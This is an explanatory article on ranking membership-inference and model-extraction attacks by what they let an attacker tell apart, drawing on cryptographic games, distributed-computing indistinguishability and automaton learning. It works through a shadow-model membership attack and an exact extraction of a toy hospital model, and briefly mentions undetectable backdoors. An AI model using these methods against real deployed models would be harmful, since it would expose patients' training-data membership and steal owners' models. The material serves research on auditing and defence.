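# Grading membership and model-extraction attacks by what they let an attacker tell apart

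## Membership attacks, extraction attacks and the proposal to rank them

Membership inference and model extraction are attacks on machine learning models. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the model's training data. In model extraction, the attacker tries to build a copy of the model from its answers. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately, with different measures of success. Both can be placed on a common scale according to what they let the attacker tell apart, which is two training sets for membership inference and two models for extraction. A group at Inria, the French national research institute for digital science, has proposed ordering attacks in roughly this way. The group does not appear to have published its hierarchy yet, but many of the definitions it needs already exist.

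### Models, queries and access

A trained model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, which a computer has set by working through examples. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within a month of discharge. It has the files of some thousands of past patients, with their age, their blood pressure and whether they came back. Those files are the training set. The numbers that training settles on are the model's parameters, or weights. A very small model for the hospital might be

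score = −6 + 0.05 × age + 0.02 × blood pressure

where the score is the log-odds of return: the logarithm of the chance of coming back divided by the chance of staying away. This model has three parameters: −6, 0.05 and 0.02. Submitting a patient's values and reading off the answer is a query. For a 70-year-old with a pressure of 140 the score is 0.3, a probability of about 57%. A large language model has billions of parameters where this one has three, and its queries are texts, but the words mean the same thing there.

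Someone with black-box access to a model sees only its answers to queries, while someone with white-box access also sees its parameters. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a paper on identifying language models, also counts gradients and activation states (the intermediate values inside the network) as white-box information. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) used both kinds of access. A language model audited clinical prediction models through a function that returned the log-odds for any inputs it submitted, without access to the weights or files. In a secondary condition, the researchers loaded the weights of two neural networks into the tool.

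The two labels each cover widely varying levels of access. In *FLIPS* (2026), Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues work under what they call strict black-box access, where the observer submits a text and gets back only a text, with no numerical scores. A log-odds value to several decimals gives the observer much more, but that access also counts as black-box. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) measures access by how many of a network's hidden layers the auditor can read. It varies this together with the number of queries (from 4 to 100 for one estimate of a fairness gap, from 100 to 3,000 per model for detecting lies) and the size of the network that carries out the audit.

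### What the two attacks seek, and who is harmed

Membership inference is possible because a model often behaves a little differently on the records it trained on. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the classic method, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker does not know the hospital's training set, so the attacker trains stand-ins, called shadow models, on other data and records which data went into each. The attacker then trains a classifier on the difference between the shadow models' confidence on their training records and their confidence on records left out, and applies it to the hospital model's answer for the patient in question. The method works well when the target is overfitted, meaning that it has fitted the peculiarities of its training data and predicts noticeably worse on new patients. Such a model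 tends to give the correct answer with more confidence for a patient in the training set than for one outside it.

A membership attack on a hospital's model harms the patient. The attacker usually has all or most of the patient's record already and learns only whether it was in the training set. But if the hospital trained its model only on people with HIV, learning that a neighbour's record was in the training set reveals that the neighbour has HIV.

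The three-parameter model gives a simple example of extraction. An attacker who receives the score submits age 0 and pressure 0 and gets −6, which is the first parameter. Age 1 and pressure 0 gives −5.95, and age 0 and pressure 1 gives −5.98. Subtracting the first score from each of these gives the other two parameters, 0.05 and 0.02, so the copy is exact. No real patient has these values, but the attack works if the service accepts arbitrary numbers. If the hospital returned only "high risk" or "low risk", each answer would show only which side of a line the patient falls on, and the attacker would need many more queries to locate the line. Large networks require other methods, which rarely produce an exact copy.

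Extraction harms whoever paid for the model. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use a model's explanations, points out that extraction strictly concerns the model's confidentiality and not any individual's privacy. It includes extraction partly because an attacker can use a stolen copy to begin a membership attack. Extraction can therefore lead to harm to the patient as well as the firm.

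### One question for both attacks

*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) calls membership inference "fundamentally a statistical decision problem". The attacker must decide which of two possible worlds produced the attacker's view. In one world, the hospital trained its model with the patient's record in the training set, and in the other, without it. The view is everything the attacker receives: the answers to queries, the parameters if they are available, and any side information, such as knowledge of the population the patients came from.

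Extraction can be described in the same way, as telling apart the models the target could be. Suppose the attacker knows that the hospital flags every patient above some age, and that the cut-off is a multiple of ten from 20 to 90, which gives eight candidate models. A query about a 55-year-old separates the four lower cut-offs from the four higher ones, and two more well-chosen queries leave a single candidate. An attacker who asked only about patients aged 10 and 100 would learn nothing, since all eight candidates give the same outputs for those ages. As in the membership attack, the attacker has to work out which of two candidates produced what they see. A successful extraction does this for every pair of candidates, or at least every pair whose difference matters.

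No query can distinguish some pairs of models. If the hospital returns only "high risk" for scores above zero and "low risk" otherwise, doubling all three parameters changes none of the answers, so a black-box attacker could never tell the doubled model from the original. This matters little to someone stealing the model, because both versions do the same job. An attacker with white-box access can tell them apart by looking at the parameters.

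Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, apply the same idea to a regulator who wants to measure a model's unfairness without extracting the model. Their auditor asks comparative questions across protected groups. In their experiments, the auditor could estimate unfairness accurately while several different models still fit all the answers. They also prove that choosing a limited set of such questions that would identify every candidate model is NP-complete. Roughly, this means nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases. This gives the owner only limited protection, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case and an attacker may well face an easier one.

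Membership inference on one record involves two cases, one where the record was in the training data and one where it was not. Training usually involves chance, so each case can produce many different models. Extraction concerns a model that already exists, and there may be an enormous number of pairs of possible models to tell apart. Grading extraction therefore requires a rule for counting these pairs, which membership inference on one record does not need.

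*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) approaches the question from the defender's side. It compares the set of outputs that a network gives on members of the training set with the set that it gives on non-members. The paper concludes that if every output in either set is within a distance δ of some output in the other, no adversary who sees only outputs can separate the two populations by more than δ, whatever computing power the adversary has. But a small distance between outputs does not make membership hard to guess. If a model returned 0.90 for every member and 0.91 for every non-member, δ would be 0.01, and an attacker who read the second decimal would be right every time. A grade that covers both attacks therefore has to be based on how often the attacker guesses correctly.

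### The Inria proposal

The plan to rank attacks by distinguishability appears in a 2026 Inria job advertisement, *Post-Doctoral Research Visit F/M From AI audits to AI security*, whose full title continues "an information gain hierarchy". The plan starts from a similarity between auditors and attackers. A regulator checking a deployed model for discrimination normally has black-box access, as does an attacker. Both want to use few queries, the regulator to avoid disturbing the service and the attacker to avoid getting caught. According to the advertisement, auditors want a precise estimate of one property, attackers want a picture of the whole model, and there should be unexplored attacks between these two goals.

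The researchers complain that attacks on AI models are numerous and seemingly independent, and that "each is treated as a separate domain". Wang and Luan (2026) make the same complaint about the literature in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*. They classify attacks by direction: membership inference runs from model to data, extraction from model to model, and two further classes start from data. They also collect known links between pairs of attacks. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker can recover training data by way of membership inference, and poisoning a training set can make its records easier to detect. "Separate domains" is therefore a little too strong, but the attacks still lack an order. Classifying them by direction doesn't rank them, since membership inference and the recovery of whole training texts both run from model to data, although the second reveals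 far more.

The advertisement also claims that an audit leaks a feature of a production model and should therefore be considered a potential threat. Inria's researchers wrote that no one had yet mentioned in the literature how close audits are to attacks. Ajarra and Basu, who work at Inria in Lille, have since made the related point that an auditor who estimates fairness by first reconstructing the model has, in effect, carried out an extraction.

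The plan is to compare attacks by the setup each one needs and the information it yields, to find the smallest attacks, and to see how they combine into larger ones. It is modelled on Herlihy's hierarchy, which ranks the basic operations of parallel computers by how many processes they can bring to agreement. The group plans to base the comparison on distinguishability, citing *Indistinguishability*, a 2020 article by Hagit Attiya and Sergio Rajsbaum on distributed computing. The group also wants to draw on property testing, the study of how few queries are enough to decide whether an object has a property or is far from having it. Attacks may combine less neatly than the plan suggests, since Wang and Luan cite a case in which a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted during training, made a later extraction less effective.

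The advertisement proposes assessing an attack by whether it permits "strong or weak distinguishability of models", but it does not define "strong" or "weak", and the ranking depends on what they mean. A strong attack could be one that separates every pair of models, and a weak attack one that separates a single pair. "Strong" could also describe the attacker's starting position, which would nearly reverse the meaning, because succeeding with access to a model's parameters is less of an achievement than succeeding with only a few text answers.

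Inria's *Post-Doctoral Research Visit F/M From AI audits to AI security* was most recently posted in August 2026, but it was already on another job site in September 2025, as a twelve-month contract. Erwan Le Merrer, an Inria researcher who studies the auditing of black-box algorithms, advertises a postdoctoral position on his website for a chair named FANG, presumably the same position. The chair belongs to Cluster SequoIA, a Breton centre for security and trust in AI that dates from 2025, according to Cluster SequoIA's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt thèses industrielles 2026* (2026). Two doctoral projects in the chair are meant to build on work of this kind. Inria's *PhD Position F/M From stealthy AI audits to stealthy AI attacks* (2025) names "the information hierarchy" as an input, and Inria's *PhD Position F/M Defending deployed AI models* (2026) relies on a formal understanding of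 what different attacks extract and how many queries they need.

No paper setting out the hierarchy seems to have appeared by early December 2026, though the group and its collaborators have published on related questions. *FLIPS*, which Le Merrer co-authored, identifies which configuration of a language model is answering. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) hide an auditor's real queries among decoys, because a provider who knows the queries can easily falsify the answers. In their example, with 400 queries split evenly between two groups, changing two answers would hide a disparity of one percentage point.

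### The order of work in grading an attack

Anyone can grade a single attack in five steps, without waiting for the hierarchy. Each step draws on published definitions, but no single publication lays out the full sequence.

The grader first names the two worlds, which takes care. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) argues that standard membership tests do not distinguish the presence of an exact record from exposure to close variants of it, so a positive result does not prove that the exact record was in the training set. Its audit uses four worlds to separate these signals. It is similarly hard to say when two models are the same. An owner looking for stolen copies counts a fine-tuned version as the same model. Richardeau and colleagues write for regulators, who need to count it as a different one because its behaviour may have changed.

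Next, the grader fixes the attacker's view: the number of queries, whether the model returns scores or only labels, whether its parameters are visible, and what the attacker knows beforehand. Three queries were enough to extract the three-parameter model when it returned scores. If it returned only yes or no, the same attacker would receive a much lower grade.

The third step is to choose a strong or weak variant of the test and to say in what sense it is strong or weak. In the hospital example, the test could measure how well the attacker does on a typical patient or on the most exposed one, and the two results can differ widely.

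The usual measure of an attack's success is its advantage, which is 0 for guessing at chance and 1 for always guessing right. An attacker who faces two equally likely worlds and guesses right 65% of the time has an advantage of 0.3.

The last step is to compare attacks, and the result depends on the earlier choices. Suppose a second attacker has the model's parameters and guesses right 75% of the time, which gives an advantage of 0.5. This higher advantage does not make the second attack better, because the first attacker reached 0.3 using only the model's answers.

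## The cryptographic test: two worlds and a guess

Since the early 1980s cryptographers have measured secrecy by means of a game. A challenger runs the system under test, and a distinguisher receives something from it and makes a guess. One round has three steps:

1. The challenger flips a fair coin, which selects one of two worlds.
2. The challenger draws a sample from the distribution that belongs to that world and hands it over.
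3. The distinguisher, which may know both distributions but has not seen the coin, names a world.

Membership inference fits this form. Suppose the hospital's model reports its confidence as high, medium or low, and the hospital could train it many times, with different records from other patients each time. When one patient's record is in the training set, the model's confidence about that patient is high in 50% of the runs, medium in 30% and low in 20%. Without the record, the figures are 20%, 30% and 50%. The distinguisher sees one answer from one run.

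A distinguisher could guess "in" after a high or medium answer and "out" after a low one. It would be right 80% of the time when the record was in and 50% of the time when it was out, which makes 65% overall and an advantage of 0.3. Subtraction gives the same figure, since the distinguisher guesses "in" 80% of the time in one world and 50% in the other. To see why the two agree, let p₁ be the chance that it guesses "in" when the record was in, and p₀ the chance that it guesses "in" when the record was out. Then

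chance of a right guess = ½ p₁ + ½ (1 − p₀)

and doubling this and subtracting 1 leaves p₁ − p₀. (If the result is negative, the distinguisher should reverse its guesses, so cryptographers usually ignore the sign.)

Both formulas appear in machine learning papers. Kammüller (2025), in *Formalisation of Security for Federated Learning with DP and Attacker Advantage*, derives one from the other by assuming that the distinguisher does equally well in both worlds. The derivation doesn't need this assumption, which is false in the hospital example. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, a theoretical paper on watermarks and attacks, measure advantage as only the excess over one half. The same distinguisher has an advantage of 0.15 on their scale. Anyone comparing grades from different papers therefore has to check the scale first.

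### The best possible guess

No distinguisher can do better than 0.3 on that single answer. Any fixed strategy can be described by a list of answers after which the distinguisher guesses "in". Its advantage is the total probability of the listed answers in the first world minus their total probability in the second. The best list therefore includes every answer that is more likely in the first world and leaves out every answer that is more likely in the second. Only "high" is more likely in the first world, and it contributes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. "Medium" is equally likely in both, so listing it doesn't change the advantage. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a random strategy is an average of fixed ones.

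This number is the total variation distance between the two distributions, also known as the statistical distance. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible answers, which here is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2010), a set of lecture slides, uses the Neyman–Pearson theorem from statistics to derive the optimal rule, which is to pick whichever world makes the observed answer more likely. This rule minimises the sum of the two error rates. In the example, the rates are 20% and 50%, and their sum, 0.7, is 1 minus the distance.

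The calculation so far assumes that the two worlds are equally likely. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!*, a survey of such games in machine learning by Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, gives a more general formula. It takes the attacker's success rate with the model, subtracts the best rate possible without it, and divides by the gap between that baseline and 100%. If only one candidate in ten is a member, an attacker who always guesses "out" is right 90% of the time. A high-confidence answer raises the chance of membership from 10% to about 22%, so "out" is still the better guess and access to the model doesn't improve the attacker's success rate. Salem and colleagues point out that the advantage at even odds is an upper bound on the advantage at any other odds, which is a good reason to use it as the standard figure.

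### Two messages and an eavesdropper

The first example of the game comes from encryption. In *Probabilistic Encryption*, Goldwasser and Micali (1984) wanted a scheme that hides all partial information about a message. They wanted this partly so that people could play cards over the telephone, where a player who learned even the colour of a hidden card would have an unfair advantage. An earlier scheme for this leaked one bit about each card.

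The definition involves two attackers. A message-finder looks for two messages whose encryptions might be distinguishable. A line-tapper then receives an encryption of one of them and tries to tell which it is. The scheme is secure if no message-finder with limited computing power can find a pair that a line-tapper with the same limit can tell apart, even if such pairs exist.

Any scheme that always encrypts a message the same way fails this test, and Goldwasser and Micali name basic RSA as an example. In a public-key system anyone can encrypt, so the line-tapper encrypts both messages, compares the results with the intercepted encryption and has an advantage of 1. Their own scheme gives each bit many possible encryptions. A toy version uses the number 21. To send a 0, the sender picks a random number that shares no factor with 21, squares it, and sends the remainder after division by 21,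 which is always 1, 4 or 16. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by 5 before taking the remainder, which gives 5, 17 or 20. The receiver, who knows that 21 is 3 × 7, divides by 3 and gets a remainder of 1 if the bit was 0 and 2 if it was 1.

Anyone can factor 21, but a real version uses the product of two very large primes. Goldwasser and Micali assume that nobody can efficiently tell the two kinds of number apart without knowing those primes. They prove that an eavesdropper who could distinguish two encrypted messages could also efficiently tell the two kinds of number apart without the primes.

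They also prove that if a scheme passes the two-message test, anything an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about the message from its encryption could also be computed without the encryption. The argument is roughly that an eavesdropper who learns something from the encryption must behave differently for different messages, and a message-finder can find two such messages by sampling. Although the game has only two worlds and a one-bit guess, it is useful for grading because success at extracting any partial information would show up in it.

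### Perfect, statistical and computational indistinguishability

Two worlds are perfectly indistinguishable if their distributions are identical, so that every distinguisher has an advantage of 0. The one-time pad achieves this by combining a message with a random key of the same length. Few systems use the one-time pad because encrypting a one-gigabyte video, for example, requires a one-gigabyte key.

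Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable if the total variation distance between them is at most a small ε. No distinguisher can then have an advantage greater than ε, even with unlimited computing power. Differential privacy, a guarantee about training algorithms, also holds against attackers with unlimited computing power.

Computational indistinguishability limits the distinguisher's resources as well. *Pseudorandom Functions* (Bogdanov and Rosen) defines two worlds as (t, ε)-indistinguishable if every distinguisher of size at most t has an advantage below ε, where size is the number of elementary operations in its circuit. *Computational Indistinguishability* (2008), a set of slides from the same course as the 2010 set, uses running time instead. Increasing t can never lower the best achievable advantage, which is at most the total variation distance between the two worlds.

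The gap between the last two notions can be as wide as possible. In Goldwasser and Micali's scheme, no number is an encryption of both 0 and 1, so the total variation distance is 1 however large the primes are. The scheme's security depends entirely on the eavesdropper's limited computing power. By contrast, Salem and colleagues found that most games in the membership inference literature set no explicit limit on the attacker's resources.

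Textbook definitions also require the advantage to be "negligible". Cryptographic schemes have a security parameter n, such as the length of the key, which the user can increase. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n. Because this definition describes only the trend as n grows, it can mislead about a single system. An advantage that equals 1 up to n = 1,000,000 and 2⁻ⁿ from then on is negligible, though a system with a shorter key has no protection. An advantage of 1/n¹⁰⁰ is not negligible, but with a 128-bit key it is 2⁻⁷⁰⁰, which is far too small to notice.

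For one fixed system, a useful security statement includes specific numbers. A cryptographer might be satisfied if 10,000 computers working for ten years could not gain an advantage of more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. In privacy attacks on trained models, much larger advantages, such as 0.01 or 0.3, are of interest, but the statement has the same form. It gives the advantage for a given number of queries and amount of computation.

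### What more samples can add

Often the distinguisher gets several samples from the same world. The hybrid argument limits how much they can help. Write A for a sample from the first world and B for one from the second, and suppose that the distinguisher receives three. It has to tell AAA from BBB. Changing one sample at a time gives the sequence

AAA, AAB, ABB, BBB

and the distinguisher's advantage between the two ends is at most the sum of its advantages over the three steps. Each step changes one sample. Someone who holds a single unknown sample could place it in the middle position, put an A of their own before it and a B of their own after it, and run the distinguisher on all three. If the distinguisher can tell AAB from ABB, it has now told A from B. So if nobody can tell A from B with an advantage above d, no step contributes more than d and the total is at most 3d. Bogdanov and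 Rosen prove the general bound: q independent samples raise an advantage of d to at most q times d.

Goldwasser and Micali had used the same idea, which they called a sampling walk, to change one message into another bit by bit. Suppose that a line-tapper answers "1" for one message 20 percentage points more often than for another, and that each message has 1,000 bits. Somewhere along the walk, two messages that differ in a single bit must have frequencies at least 0.02 percentage points apart. The line-tapper could use that gap to guess an encrypted bit slightly better than chance, which Goldwasser and Micali's assumption rules out.

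The true advantage can be close to the bound or far below it, depending on the kind of evidence. In both cases below, d = 0.01, so an attacker can guess right 50.5% of the time from one sample. In the first, the model answers "yes" 50.5% of the time in one world and 49.5% in the other. In the second, a phrase found only in the patient's record appears in one answer in a hundred in one world and never in the other.

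| Independent samples | Hybrid bound | Slight bias | Rare giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The advantage from a slight bias at first grows roughly with the square root of the number of samples. The advantage from a rare giveaway nearly reaches the bound at ten samples, because seeing the giveaway once tells the attacker which world they are in. From 100 samples on, the bound no longer rules out any advantage.

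The bound holds only for independent samples, and the answers to repeated queries of one trained model are not independent, because they all come from the same training run. Consider a function that multiplies its input by a secret random number a, adds a secret random number b and returns the remainder after division by 101. Its answers to any two different inputs are perfectly indistinguishable from random numbers. A third answer makes the function distinguishable, because its value at 3 must be twice its value at 2 minus its value at 1, up to a multiple of 101. Truly random answers satisfy this once in 101 times. The advantage is therefore exactly 0 for one or two queries and about 0.99 for three, whereas multiplying the single-query advantage by three gives 0.

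### Weak and strong pseudorandomness

For systems that answer queries, cryptographers let the distinguisher send queries as part of the game. The standard example is a pseudorandom function, a family of functions with one for each value of a secret key. In one world, the challenger picks a random key and answers queries with the corresponding function. In the other, the challenger answers with a function chosen at random from all possible functions. The distinguisher has to guess which world it is in.

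Block ciphers such as AES are closely related to pseudorandom functions. A textbook chapter, also titled *Pseudorandom Functions*, describes AES as a family of permutations with 128-bit keys and 128-bit inputs and outputs. A permutation never gives the same output for two different inputs, so AES should be compared with a random permutation. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power would win this game after two queries by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, since a random permutation would almost never match any of them on both answers. AES can therefore be pseudorandom only against distinguishers with limited computing power.

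Cryptographers grade these families by how the distinguisher may query them. A weak pseudorandom function only has to look random at inputs the challenger picks at random. An ordinary pseudorandom function has to look random at inputs the distinguisher chooses, and each choice may depend on earlier answers. Bogdanov and Rosen also define an intermediate, nonadaptive version, where the distinguisher must submit all its inputs at once.

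These requirements differ. Suppose a good pseudorandom function with 128-bit inputs is changed so that it returns 0 at input 0, whatever the key. A distinguisher that sees the answers at a million random inputs has a chance below 10⁻³² of finding the change, but one that can choose its inputs can query 0 and detect it immediately. (Backdoors in models can work like this, and Głuch and colleagues cite one construction that no efficient test can detect.) A similar change separates the nonadaptive version from the ordinary one. Suppose the function instead returns some unpredictable value v at input 0, and returns 0 at input v. To detect this change, a distinguisher has to see the answer at 0 before choosing its next query.

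A strong pseudorandom permutation must also withstand inverse queries, in which the distinguisher submits an output and receives the input that produced it. This represents an attacker who can get chosen ciphertexts decrypted. One can alter a good cipher so that it maps its own key to 0. Forward queries reveal this only if the distinguisher happens to submit the key, but a single inverse query on 0 returns the key. Few prediction models allow inverse queries, because many different patients receive the same score.

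Even "random inputs" can be ambiguous. Pietrzak and Sjödin, in *Weak Pseudorandom Functions in Minicrypt*, found natural weak pseudorandom functions that stop being secure if the distinguisher learns the randomness used to generate the inputs. A test's description therefore has to specify whether the distinguisher gets such side information.

"Strong" and "weak" here describe what a system withstands. For attacks the order is reversed, so an attack that works from random inputs ranks above one that needs chosen inputs. Sometimes choosing the inputs makes little difference. For example, an attacker can recover the hospital's three parameters from the scores of almost any three real patients, as long as their ages and blood pressures don't lie on a straight line.

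### From ciphers to trained models

A trained model has no security parameter, which is a setting the hospital could raise to make its model safer by a predictable amount. Without one, a negligible advantage has no meaning for that model. Głuch and colleagues restore the parameter by studying an infinite family of learning tasks, one for each input length. This lets them prove theorems about how much computation attackers and defenders need, but it does not give a grade for the one model the hospital has deployed.

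There is also no secret key. Bogdanov and Rosen define pseudorandomness only for families with a random key, because the requirement makes no sense for a single fixed function, where a distinguisher could have some of the function's answers built in. The same problem arises with two known models. If they disagree about 70-year-olds, a distinguisher with this fact built in can tell them apart with one query and an advantage of 1. For the game to measure anything, something about the models must be uncertain. In membership inference, the uncertainty can come from training, through the choice of the other records and the random initial weights. In extraction, the grader has to supply a set of candidate models and say how likely each one is. Salem and colleagues state the general condition that the publicly known settings of the game must not already determine the right guess.

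Finally, nobody knows the distribution of the hospital's patient data. In the encryption game, by contrast, the algorithm is public, so a line-tapper can produce as many sample encryptions of either message as it likes. Salem and colleagues report that most membership attacks assume the attacker has other data distributed like the training data, and that the games represent this by giving the attacker the distribution itself. A real attacker has only whatever similar records are available. The 50%, 30% and 20% in the example would then be estimates, and each run used to estimate them would require training another model.

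## The distributed-computing test: what one observer can see

The Inria group's plan takes its notion of distinguishability from distributed computing, the study of systems in which several computers work together by exchanging messages or sharing memory. Each computer has only a partial view of what happens, made up of its input, the messages it has received and the steps it has taken. An execution is one complete run of the system, including events outside a given computer's view. Two executions are indistinguishable to a computer if its view is the same in both. If the computer follows a fixed program, it must then act the same way in both.

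This definition contains no probabilities, since two views either match or they don't. Researchers use it mainly to prove that a task is impossible. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls that such proofs, which are very hard to find for ordinary algorithms, turned out to be feasible for distributed ones. They are feasible because each computer in a distributed system has to act on local information alone.

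### Two servers and an unreliable line

The standard example is the two generals problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. In a hospital version, the prediction model runs on two servers, A and B, and the hospital wants to update it. Patients shouldn't get different scores from different servers, so either both servers switch to the new model or both keep the old one. Each server has an input, which is 1 if it is ready to switch and 0 if it isn't. The servers can send each other messages, but any message may get lost.

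*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) sets three requirements for problems of this kind. The servers must always make the same decision, and make it within a fixed number of rounds. If their inputs are equal and every message arrives, the decision must match the inputs. No fixed program can meet all three requirements. The shortest case has one round, in which each server sends its input to the other.

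| Run | A's input | B's input | A's message | B's message | Server with the same view in the next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | arrives | arrives | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | lost | arrives | B |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | lost | lost | A |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | lost | lost | B |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | lost | lost | A |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | arrives | lost | B |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | arrives | arrives | – |

In run 1 both servers must switch. Run 2 looks the same to A, which has input 1 and receives a 1 from B in both runs. So A switches in run 2, and B must too because the servers must agree. B receives nothing in either run 2 or run 3, so B also switches in run 3, and A must too. The same reasoning applies to each later run in the table, so both servers switch in run 7. But in run 7 both inputs are 0 and both messages arrive, so both servers should have stayed.

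Adding rounds of confirmation doesn't help. One can still remove the messages one at a time, starting with the last to arrive. The sender of that last message can't find out whether it arrived, because no later message arrives. With ten rounds of one message each way, the chain has 42 steps instead of 6, but it leads to the same contradiction.

The argument is easier to picture as a graph. Each dot is a possible run, and a line joins two dots if some server has the same view in both runs. The line is labeled with that server's name. The one-round program has 16 possible runs, since there are four pairs of inputs and four ways for the two messages to arrive or get lost. Losing a message never changes its sender's view, so a path of lines connects every run to the one with the same inputs and no deliveries. The four runs without deliveries form a ring, because changing one server's input then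 makes no difference to the other. The whole graph is therefore connected, and because the servers must agree, they have to make the same decision in all 16 runs. If the connection were reliable, only four runs would be possible, with no lines between them, because each server would know both inputs. The servers could then switch when both inputs were 1 and not otherwise.

The graph can also show how much communication a task needs. Suppose messages always arrive but servers may crash, possibly partway through sending a round of messages. Aspnes proves that if up to f of at least f + 2 servers can crash, agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds in the worst case, because with fewer rounds the graph stays connected. A simple algorithm, in which every server keeps passing on all the inputs it has heard, needs only f + 1 rounds. With four servers and up to two crashes, three rounds are enough because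 at least one round must be free of crashes.

### One observer or all of them

In the table, the server with the unchanged view alternates between A and B. Each server can tell run 1 from run 7, since its input is 1 in run 1 and 0 in run 7. The two runs are connected only because the servers have to agree. If A's view stayed the same at every step of a chain, it would also be the same at both ends, and the chain would be unnecessary. An attacker on a model is usually a single observer who doesn't have to agree with anyone, so the idea of a view carries over to attacks more easily than the chain argument does.

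A stricter relation requires every computer in the system to have the same view in both executions. Database designers use it for programs that run at the same time. For example, the steps of a program changing a patient's address may be interleaved with those of another changing the same patient's blood pressure. Designers accept an interleaved execution, and call it serializable, if every program has the same view as in an execution where the programs ran one after another. Programmers can then check many properties of their code as if only one program ran at a time.

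"All" here covers only the programs in the system, so a technician with a stopwatch might still tell the two executions apart. Similarly, if two models give the same answer to every query but take different amounts of time to do so, only an attacker who can time the answers can tell them apart.

### What a black box reveals about its states

The part of this theory closest to attacks on models involves one observer and one unknown machine. The machine could, for example, have two buttons, a and b, a lamp, and a fixed number of internal states. Each press moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one, and the lamp is on in some states and off in others. Computer scientists call such a device a finite automaton. The observer can reset it, press any sequence of buttons and look at the lamp, but can't open it.

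In 1956 Edward Moore proved that for any machine and any finite set of experiments, some other machine would have given the same results, although a further experiment would tell the two apart. For example, someone who has tried all 2,047 sequences of up to ten presses on a two-button device can't rule out another device that behaves the same until the eleventh press.

Moore's theorem puts no limit on the number of states the other machine may have. An observer who knows that the device has at most n states can identify its behaviour by trying every sequence of up to 2n presses. That means 511 sequences for four states and more than 10³⁰ for fifty. Choosing the sequences cleverly doesn't always help. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) refers to an argument based on passwords. Suppose the lamp comes on only after one particular sequence of 20 presses. A device with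 22 states can do this, but there are about a million possible passwords, and each wrong guess rules out only one.

The observer never sees a state directly, but the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives a way to define states from behaviour alone. A history is the sequence of presses so far. Two histories are distinguishable if some further sequence of presses leaves the lamp on after one of them and off after the other. Histories that are not distinguishable belong to the same class. According to the theorem, these classes are the states of the smallest machine with that behaviour.

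Suppose the lamp is on whenever the number of b presses leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and pressing a does nothing. The histories bb and bab are in the same class, because no later presses can tell them apart. A single b and the empty history are in different classes, because two more presses of b turn the lamp on after the first but not after the second. There are four classes, so every device that behaves like this has at least four states. A device could have eight, if it counted to eight and lit the lamp at three and seven, but no sequence of presses would reveal the extra states. The hospital model with all its parameters doubled is similar, because the yes-or-no answers can't reveal the doubling.

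No finite automaton can have a behaviour that produces infinitely many classes. For example, suppose a lamp is on whenever its two buttons have been pressed equally often. The histories a, aa, aaa and so on are all distinguishable from one another, so the device would need to count without limit.

### Learning the machine with L*

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that finds the smallest machine with far fewer questions than an exhaustive search. L* uses two kinds of query. A membership query asks for the answer on one input, which here means whether the lamp is on after a given sequence. (It is unrelated to membership inference.) In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete machine, and a teacher either confirms that it behaves like the device or returns a counterexample, an input on which the two differ.

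The learner keeps a list of histories that lead to different states, and a list of test continuations that prove they are different. Worrell (2017), in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*, traces the algorithm on the four-state lamp:

1. The learner starts with the empty history and no continuations except the empty one. The lamp is off at the start and still off after one press of either button. The learner therefore proposes a one-state machine whose lamp never comes on. The teacher returns the counterexample bbb.
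2. The learner looks for the point where the proposal goes wrong. The proposal treats b like the empty history, but the continuation bb turns the lamp on after b and not after the empty history. So b becomes a second state and bb becomes a test.
3. Under the tests so far, bb looks like the empty history. The learner proposes a machine that alternates between two states, again with the lamp always off, and the teacher returns bbb again. This time the error is in treating bb like the empty history, since one more b separates them. So bb becomes a third state and b becomes a test.
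4. The history bbb matches none of the three states, because the lamp is on, so the learner adds it without the teacher's help. A fourth b gives the same results as the empty history, and pressing a never changes anything. The learner proposes a ring of four states, and the teacher confirms it.

By then the learner has this table, in which every row is different:

| History | Lamp now | Lamp after b | Lamp after bb |
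|---|---|---|---|
| empty | off | off | off |
| b | off | off | on |
| bb | off | on | off |
| bbb | on | off | off |

The trace takes 19 different membership queries and three equivalence queries. In general, suppose the smallest machine has m states, there are k buttons and the longest counterexample has n presses. Worrell shows that L* needs at most m equivalence queries and about

m²(1 + k) + m log₂ n

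membership queries. The list of histories can never grow beyond m, because any two histories on it lead to different states, and every counterexample adds at least one. A fifty-state device with two buttons and counterexamples of up to 100 presses takes fewer than 8,000 membership queries, compared with more than 10³⁰ for the exhaustive search.

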